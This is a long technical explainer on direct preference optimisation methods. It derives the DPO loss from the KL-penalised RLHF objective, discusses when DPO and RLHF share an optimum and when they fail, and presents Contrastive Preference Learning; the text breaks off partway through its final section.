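# Training policies from preferences by contrasting the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred trajectories

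## Trajectories, preference labels and the two-stage method

Direct alignment algorithms train a model on pairwise judgements. Someone marks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and training makes that one more probable relative to the other. The model can be a language model answering a question, a controller moving a robot arm, or a software agent navigating a website. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the name for algorithms that optimise the model directly on preference pairs, without first learning a separate model of what people like.

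The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The first fits a separate reward model, a network that scores behaviour, to the judgements. The second trains the original model to get high scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert describes preference training, by either route, as one of three kinds of training that currently follow a language model's pretraining. The other two are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

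### Policies and trajectories

A policy π is a probability distribution over actions given a state, with π(a | s) the probability of taking action a in state s. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, where the state is the room temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The parameters θ are the weights of the network that computes these probabilities, and training a policy means changing θ.

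A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, for T steps. Its probability depends on where it starts, what the policy chooses and how the environment responds:

p_π(τ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of the initial state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment moves to the next state, and the product runs over the T steps. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum:

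log p_π(τ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term contains θ. We call it the trajectory's log-likelihood and write it as log π(τ). This notation is common but slightly loose, since π(τ) is a product of action probabilities and not the full probability of the trajectory. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) also uses it.

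The environment terms are usually unknown. For example, nobody has a formula for the probability that a web page loads with a particular advert, or that a gripper slips. So it matters a lot whether a training method needs these terms.

Suppose first that two policies, π and a second one π_ref, face the same trajectory. The initial state and the transitions are identical in both probabilities, so they cancel in the ratio:

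p_π(τ) / p_ref(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)

This identity is much older than preference training. Reinforcement learning uses it for importance sampling, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) writes out the cancellation factor by factor. *InterQ-RL* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to language agents that call tools. A tool's output becomes part of the context for later actions and so affects their probabilities, but it contributes no factor of its own.

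Now take one policy and two trajectories, τ⁺ and τ⁻. Here nothing forces the environment terms to be equal:

log p_π(τ⁺) − log p_π(τ⁻) = log π(τ⁺) − log π(τ⁻) + C

The constant C collects the differences in initial-state and transition probabilities. It does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero, and preference losses leave it out. Strictly, this is a choice about what to score, because C does not cancel in general. Most of these losses are nonlinear, so including C would change how strongly a given pair affects the parameter update. But C measures chance in the environment and carries no information about the policy's choices, so there is a decent case for dropping it. For plain text, two answers to the same prompt have C = 0 because appending a token is deterministic.

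### Preference labels

A preference pair consists of a preferred trajectory τ⁺ and a dispreferred trajectory τ⁻. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected such data by showing contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each clip showed a one- to two-second segment of a longer trajectory. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds, and the method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

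The contractors could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses much the same format, with fixed-length segments and a label that takes one of three values, one of them for a tie. A pair in the form (τ⁺, τ⁻) cannot represent a tie, and the basic direct losses assume a strict choice.

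Preference labels need not come from people. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) trained agents in Minecraft. On tasks where the game supplies a reward, they used it only to rank trajectories, taking the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred.

Alfano and colleagues give both trajectories in a pair the same start state, just as two answers to one prompt share that prompt. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments at will, so their segments generally began in different states. They acknowledge that this makes the raters' answers harder to interpret. For example, a rater may like a segment because the robot started it upright.

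### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a model of their preferences has to output a probability. The usual tool is the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At z = 0 it gives 0.5, at z = 2 about 0.88 and at z = −2 about 0.12.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a score, and that the probability of preferring one item to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. With R(τ) as the score of a trajectory,

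P(τ⁺ ≻ τ⁻) = exp R(τ⁺) / [ exp R(τ⁺) + exp R(τ⁻) ] = σ( R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻) )

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. In their version R(τ) is the sum of the rewards r(sₜ, aₜ) along the segment. Reinforcement learning often multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; RLHF on language models normally sets γ = 1. Nor does the score have to be a sum of rewards at all. Contrastive Preference Learning, a later method, starts from regret, the shortfall relative to the best available behaviour.

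Only the difference in scores matters, so adding the same constant to both has no effect. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. This limitation is convenient in the derivation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method.

The model's assumptions can fail. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that changing the preference model is then not enough, because maximising a reward already presupposes that responses can be put in order. The model also implies that the chance of error approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, but a tired rater can press the wrong button on even the easiest comparison. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance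 that the answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are.

### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage fits a reward model r_φ, with parameters φ, by minimising

L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(τ⁺) − r_φ(τ⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. This is logistic regression with a neural network supplying the scores: the input is a pair, and the thing to predict is which member won. For language models the network is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

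The second stage freezes r_φ and trains the policy to maximise

E[ r_φ(τ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is now over trajectories that the policy itself generates. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before preference training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

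The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric because the average is over P, so the penalty above is large where π often does things that π_ref would hardly ever do. For trajectories, it is the average of log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ), because the transitions cancel, as shown earlier. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy because a reward model is only reliable on behaviour that resembles its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason first in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and add that the penalty preserves variety in the output and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues had no frozen reference policy in their objective. They gathered new comparisons while the agent trained, and found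 that this kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Implementations subtract β · (log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ)) from the reward and pass the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which for a long time was mostly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). By Lambert's count, PPO involves four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value function that estimates future reward. It also generates fresh trajectories throughout training. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. A direct method trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, like an ordinary classifier, and needs at most one other model, the reference policy.

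### The general form of the direct losses

Nearly all the direct losses fit one template:

L(θ) = E[ f( βh − m ) ]

The raw margin h is the score of τ⁺ minus the score of τ⁻. In the simplest case, the score is the log-likelihood log π(τ). If the loss uses a reference policy, the score is the log-ratio log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ), in which the environment terms cancel exactly within each trajectory. Some losses also divide the score by the number of steps. This is called length normalisation, and the resulting log-likelihood is described as "averaged".

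With a reference policy, computing the raw margin for a pair requires four log-likelihoods. The DPO code in Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* subtracts the policy's log-likelihood for the dispreferred response from its log-likelihood for the preferred one, does the same for the reference policy, and subtracts the second difference from the first. It then multiplies the result by β.

β is the scaling coefficient. Papers also call it α, τ or temperature; the symbol from here on is β. It pays to keep h and βh apart, as *LSC-DPO* (2026) does with separate names for the preference margin and the scaled preference margin, because h changes as the policy learns while β is ordinarily a setting that someone picks in advance.

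The target margin m is zero in DPO. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a study of web agents, compares DPO with SimPO, which has no reference policy and uses a target margin, set to 0.5 in the study. SimPO multiplies the raw margin by β before subtracting m, so a pair with a raw margin of m/β is treated the same as a tied pair would be under a loss with no target margin. The SimPO paper writes this constant as γ, but this report uses m because γ already denotes the discount factor.

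That leaves f, which should fall as the margin grows. Tang and colleagues show that three published methods differ mainly in this choice. With z for the quantity inside the brackets:

| Method | f(z) | Behaviour for large z |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | flat at zero once z reaches 1 |
| Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) | (z − 1)² | rises again after z = 1 |

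DPO's function is strictly decreasing, SLiC's is nearly so, and IPO's decreases only up to a certain value of h. Tang and colleagues require only that f slope downwards at zero, so that training moves a policy that scores the two trajectories equally towards the preferred one. All three functions depend on the pair only through h, so the loss does not change if both scores rise or fall by the same amount.

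### An example pair

An invented pair of trajectories makes the losses easier to compare. The preferred trajectory has 6 steps and the dispreferred one 3, and both start from the same state. They could be answers of six and three tokens to one prompt, or two attempts at a task on a website. The lengths differ because text and agent data seldom have segments of equal length, though robotics data often does. *From r to Q* (2024) therefore writes its loss for two trajectories of N and M steps.

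Under the reference policy, every step has log-probability −1.0. After some training, the current policy assigns log-probability −0.9 to each preferred step and −1.1 to each dispreferred step.

| | Steps | Per step, π_ref | Per step, π | log π_ref(τ) | log π(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, τ⁺ | 6 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −6.0 | −5.4 |
| Dispreferred, τ⁻ | 3 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −3.0 | −3.3 |

A step that had a 37% probability under the reference policy now has about 41% if it belongs to τ⁺ and about 33% if it belongs to τ⁻, so every step has moved in the right direction. The policy's action probabilities still multiply to about 0.5% for the preferred trajectory and 3.7% for the dispreferred one, because the preferred trajectory has six steps and the dispreferred one has three, and each additional factor below 1 makes the product smaller.

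## Deriving the DPO loss from reward maximisation

DPO starts from the same objective as the second stage of RLHF, but solves it with algebra instead of reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues treats a whole response τ to a prompt x as a single choice with probability π(τ | x). This works for text, where the environment is deterministic. A later section covers tasks with stochastic environments.

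### The optimum of the penalised objective

For one prompt and any reward function r, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, τ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over responses that π generates, so they fit inside one average:

J(π) = E[ r(x, τ) − β · log( π(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x) ) ]

Now take out a factor of −β, and write r/β as log exp(r/β) so that it can join the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(τ | x) / ( π_ref(τ | x) · exp( r(x, τ)/β ) ) ) ]

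This is almost a KL divergence between π and the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator's values, summed over all responses, don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function Z(x), turns them into a proper distribution π*:

Z(x) = Σ_τ π_ref(τ | x) · exp( r(x, τ)/β )

π*(τ | x) = π_ref(τ | x) · exp( r(x, τ)/β ) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

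The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses differ in reward by 1 and β is 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could rarely use it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token responses.

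### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, τ) = β · log( π*(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is identical in both rewards and cancels:

P(τ⁺ ≻ τ⁻ | x) = σ( β · log( π*(τ⁺ | x) / π_ref(τ⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π*(τ⁻ | x) / π_ref(τ⁻ | x) ) )

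Neither the reward nor the partition function appears any more. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ(βh) ]

h = log( π_θ(τ⁺ | x) / π_ref(τ⁺ | x) ) − log( π_θ(τ⁻ | x) / π_ref(τ⁻ | x) )

The DPO loss is the logistic regression loss that fits the reward model in RLHF, with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r_φ. DPO doesn't need a second stage to optimise the policy, because any policy is already the optimum for its own implicit reward. Substituting that reward into the formula for π* gives back π_θ.

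In the example pair, the preferred trajectory has a log-ratio of −5.4 − (−6.0) = +0.6, and the dispreferred trajectory has a log-ratio of −3.3 − (−3.0) = −0.3. The raw margin h is therefore 0.9. With β = 0.1, the paper's default, the scaled margin is 0.09, the predicted probability that a rater prefers τ⁺ is 52.2%, and the loss is 0.649. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so h is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

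### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref). They count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, τ) = r(x, τ) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because preferences depend only on the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies every response's weight by the same amount and cancels when the weights are normalised.

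By the theorem, if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. It is unique because if the implicit rewards of two policies differed by f(x), their probabilities would differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so f(x) must be zero.

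So DPO loses no generality with respect to rewards. But the theorem allows π to be any distribution, and a network with finitely many parameters can represent only some distributions.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) derives the same log-ratio without reinforcement learning. It assumes that preferred responses come from the reference policy π_ref, that dispreferred ones come from another policy π_l, and that π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β. Under that assumption, fitting the preferences recovers the target policy π* if and only if the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. In a synthetic test built to satisfy the assumption, DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, SimPO and two other losses. This confirms the theorem but is little evidence of how often real preference data have this structure.

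### What one update does

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference policy is frozen, so its terms drop out of the derivative of h, and the gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−βh) · [ ∇ log π_θ(τ⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(τ⁻ | x) ]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the preferred response's log-likelihood up and the second pushes the dispreferred response's down. Because both terms act on the same parameters, the net change in either log-likelihood can differ from the change its own term would produce alone.

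The factor σ(−βh) is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.478 for the example pair. With β = 0.1, a raw margin of 30 in the right direction brings it down to 0.05, while a raw margin of 30 in the wrong direction raises it to 0.95. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has the two responses swapped, which would give the largest weight to pairs already ranked correctly. The version in the main text is the right one.)

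Rafailov and colleagues say that removing the weight can make the model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises log π(τ⁺) and lowers log π(τ⁻), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. They used it in their movie review experiments but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were mostly meaningless. The appendix shows two of its summaries of Reddit posts, and both soon start repeating the word "when" over and over.

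Two samples are weak evidence, and the paper gives no measured comparison on that task, but the explanation is plausible. The log-likelihood of a dispreferred response has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep falling indefinitely as that response becomes less likely, whatever this does to the rest of the model. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.7% at a scaled margin of 5. The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight, so a constant weight removes the reference policy from training.

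### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF both reach π*, the optimal policy for the raters' true reward, if three conditions hold. First, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Second, the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and comparisons link all the responses, directly or through a chain. Third, the policy class contains π*. RLHF also needs a reward model that can represent the true reward.

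To see why these suffice, take a pair for which a share p of raters prefers τ⁺. The loss on that pair is lowest when σ(βh) = p. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the result as a ratio:

π*(τ⁺ | x) / π*(τ⁻ | x) = [ π_ref(τ⁺ | x) / π_ref(τ⁻ | x) ] · [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

If comparisons link all the responses, these ratios fix every response's probability relative to every other. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so only one policy has these ratios.

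Suppose that 75% of raters prefer τ⁺ in the example pair. The odds are then 3, and with β = 0.1 they are raised to the power 1/β = 10, which gives 59,049. The reference policy makes τ⁺ about 0.05 times as probable as τ⁻, so the optimal policy makes τ⁺ about 2,900 times as probable as τ⁻. This requires a raw margin of 11, but the policy in the example has reached only 0.9. Kim and colleagues note that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep a model from reaching the optimum. If every rater prefers τ⁺, the odds are infinite and there is no finite optimum, so the choice of β matters more.

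Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, namely that π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. With Δr for the difference in true reward, the formula for π* gives

log π*(τ⁺ | x) − log π*(τ⁻ | x) = log π_ref(τ⁺ | x) − log π_ref(τ⁻ | x) + Δr/β

In the example, the reference policy's difference is −3. With β = 0.1, the condition therefore holds only if Δr exceeds 0.3, which means that more than about 57% of raters prefer τ⁺. The example policy also illustrates their worry about training, since its loss has fallen but it still gives τ⁻ a higher probability (3.7%) than τ⁺ (0.5%).

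The warning is fair, but this condition determines whether the optimal policy ranks the two responses as the raters do, not whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent in the usual sense. The derivation never assumes that π* ranks the pair correctly. When the condition fails, RLHF's optimum also favours the dispreferred response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and under the three conditions above DPO's optimum is the same policy.

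They add that a policy can get stuck before it reverses a bad ranking because DPO's weight shrinks. The severity depends on β and the reference policy. In the example, the two responses become equally likely at h = 3, where the weight is still 0.43. If the reference policy's difference had been −50, the weight at that point would be below 0.01. To address this, they propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a constraint to the RLHF objective that pushes the optimum to rank the pair correctly.

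### Preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit cyclic preferences, and it can also fail to fit preferences that have a consistent order. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Log-odds add under the model, so A must beat C with log-odds of 0.41 + 0.41, a probability of 69%. If 90% of raters prefer A to C, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the majority preferences follow the order A, B, C.

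Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit by taking a triangle of responses and adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They call the average of the squared sum the triangle-curl, and it appears in their bounds on the DPO loss. A larger network can remove the error that comes from limited capacity, but not the error that comes from triangle-curl. If all the preference probabilities and predictions are bounded away from 0 and 1, a nonzero triangle-curl guarantees some excess loss for a network of any size.

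Wills and colleagues also relate excess loss to accuracy, here meaning how often the policy, compared with the reference policy, shifts probability towards the response that a rater chose. Where raters disagree, even the best possible accuracy is below 100%. The policy's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore put accuracy up to 20 percentage points below the best possible, though the gap may be much smaller.

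RLHF shares this failure because its reward model also gives each response a single score. If the policy and the reward model are both flexible enough and the data cover the responses, the two methods fit the same imperfect scores and reach the same policy, which departs from the raters' preferences.

### Data that miss some responses

DPO's loss only involves responses that appear in the data. If a prompt has three possible answers and the data compare only A and B, a policy that gives them 60% and 30% has the same loss as one that gives them 2% and 1% and puts the remaining 97% on C. RLHF trains on the policy's own samples, so it would sample C, score it with the reward model, and apply the KL penalty if the reference policy rarely produces it. The reward model's score for C could still be wrong, but the penalty limits how far that score can move the policy from the reference.

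Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *The Importance of Online Data*, proving that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimum. Global coverage means that π(τ | x)/π_ref(τ | x) stays below some constant for every policy and every response. Without it, the trained policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, even though the derivation began with a penalty on that divergence. For RLHF, it is enough that the bound holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

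Global coverage is a demanding condition for text. The preferred response in the example has a reference probability of e⁻⁶, so the constant must be at least 403 to allow for a policy that always gives this response. For a 100-token response with the same log-probability per token, it must be at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Language models generalise between similar responses, so the situation in practice is better than this worst case, but with a constant this large the formal guarantee offers little for long responses.

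Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summarisation, the method beat DPO on quality, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference policy.

### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

DPO can fail even with full coverage if the policy class is too small. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. It can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely, and vice versa.

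Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. Raters prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this rate by setting βθ close to 1. With β = 10, θ becomes 0.1. Increasing θ makes the first response more likely but the second, which is the best, less likely, so the probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1% and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead set θ to about −0.05, which would raise the average reward. DPO also reaches −0.05 if most of the comparisons are between the first response and the second.

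The example assumes unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and perfect optimisation, so the failure must have another cause. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the reward closest to the true one among those its policy class can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The weights make no difference if the policy class can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which pairs were collected.

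Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers the offsets towards changes in reward that would not alter RLHF's optimum, at least for small changes in the policy. In the three-response example, the true rewards 2, 3 and 1 split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The first two offsets are equal, so they favour neither of the two responses between which the policy can shift probability. The offsets account for the first response's advantage over the third, so θ no longer has to fit it.

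They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. The gains are large, but they don't show that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy, since the offsets might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

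RLHF's reward model can also be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO in all four cases, assuming unlimited data and judging each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
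| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

The case that favours RLHF is probably more common. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token in light of what may follow, so its target mixes the reward with the reference policy's likely continuations. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes a policy more likely to fall short of its target than a reward model of the same size. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's own responses, does not always close the gap.

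They also find a difference when both models are large enough but data are limited. They construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, but DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. DPO cannot use the sparsity in the same way because its target policy depends on many features even though the reward depends on few. The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for a small set of relevant features, which is hard to compute. A more practical estimator has a slower guaranteed rate.

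Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) are consistent with this. RLHF did better than DPO when Shi and colleagues froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave it a perfect reward model. DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

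## Contrastive Preference Learning, a loss derived from regret

In RLHF and DPO, the Bradley-Terry model scores each trajectory by its total reward. For a short clip of a robot's movement, total reward can be a poor predictor of what people prefer. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) scores segments by regret instead. The resulting loss needs neither a reward model nor a reference policy.

### Why regret may describe preferences better

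Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Suppose two segments both end short of the goal, one heading towards it and one away. Each has a total reward of zero, so a model based on summed reward predicts that raters will split evenly, but almost anyone would pick the one heading towards the goal.

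Regret separates the two segments because it takes into account where each one leaves the agent. Let V\*(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the optimal policy, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected future reward if the agent first takes action a and then follows that policy. The optimal advantage A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed:

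regret(τ) = −Σₜ A\*(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With discounting, step t gets the weight γᵗ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both segments start five steps from the goal and last three steps. A state d steps from the goal has a value of 0.9ᵈ. The segment that heads straight for the goal has no regret. The other ends eight steps away, so the agent needs at least eleven steps in total instead of five, and the regret is 0.9⁵ − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.28. Putting regret into the logistic function gives a 57% chance that a rater prefers the segment heading for the goal. If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1, the chance would be 94%.

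*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model. In one of its examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the car that is about to crash, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. Regret is also unaffected by luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but summed reward favours the winning purchase.

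To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount on most moves. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On these preferences, a coin flip has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model.

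The gap is modest, with the regret model giving a typical answer a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for summed reward. Pairs with the same difference in summed reward provide more direct evidence. Among these, participants still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They had practised the game and knew every reward in dollars, which must have helped them recognise good play, as raters need to do to judge regret.

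The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons, covering all segments of a given length, determine which policies are optimal, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. For example, in a game that gives a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Yet preferences based on summed reward stay the same, because the change adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length.

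Most reward models assume that people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people actually judge by regret. The network meant to learn the reward then learns an approximation of A\* instead. Hejna and colleagues prove that, in the setting they use for CPL, mistaking A\* for the reward is harmless in principle because a task with A\* as its reward has the same optimal policy as the original task.

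### From regret to a loss

Fitting a reward function to regret-based preferences is awkward, because V\* and Q\* change whenever the reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues approximated them in small grid worlds with a reward that was linear in a few known features. CPL avoids the problem by working in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the usual objective:

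J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

In each state, the optimal policy maximises the average of Q\*(s, a) − β log π(a | s). This is the problem that the DPO derivation solved for whole responses, minus the reference policy, and the solution has the same form:

π\*(a | s) = exp( Q\*(s, a)/β ) / Σ_b exp( Q\*(s, b)/β )

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, and β times its logarithm equals V\*(s). The formula therefore simplifies to π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a)/β), or

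A\*(s, a) = β log π\*(a | s)

So the optimal policy's log-probabilities already contain the advantages. (V\* now includes the bonus for randomness, so with a finite set of actions even the best action has a negative advantage unless the policy always takes it.) CPL substitutes β log π for A\* in the regret model and fits π to the preferences by maximum likelihood:

L_CPL(θ) = −E[ log σ(βh) ]

h = Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻)

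In their experiments, Hejna and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes h the plain difference between two log-likelihoods, log π(τ⁺) − log π(τ⁻).

The derivation holds when transitions are random. It also gives a better reason for leaving out C, the constant for the environment's contribution to the two trajectories' probabilities. An advantage averages over everything the environment might do next, so a lucky transition does not raise a segment's score.

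Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers π\*, given unlimited regret-based preferences and a flexible enough policy. Comparing two segments that differ only in their last action shows why. The loss on that comparison is lowest when the policy's probability ratio between the two actions matches that of π\*. If the ratios match for all actions in every state, the policies are identical, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. With less data, the policy is at least optimal for the reward r = β log π, just as any policy in DPO is optimal for its own implicit reward.

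### DPO as a special case

DPO corresponds to segments that are one step long, start from the same state and end the task. For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the single action is the entire response τ. Nothing follows the action, so Q\*(x, τ) is just the reward, and

A\*(x, τ) = r(x, τ) − V\*(x)

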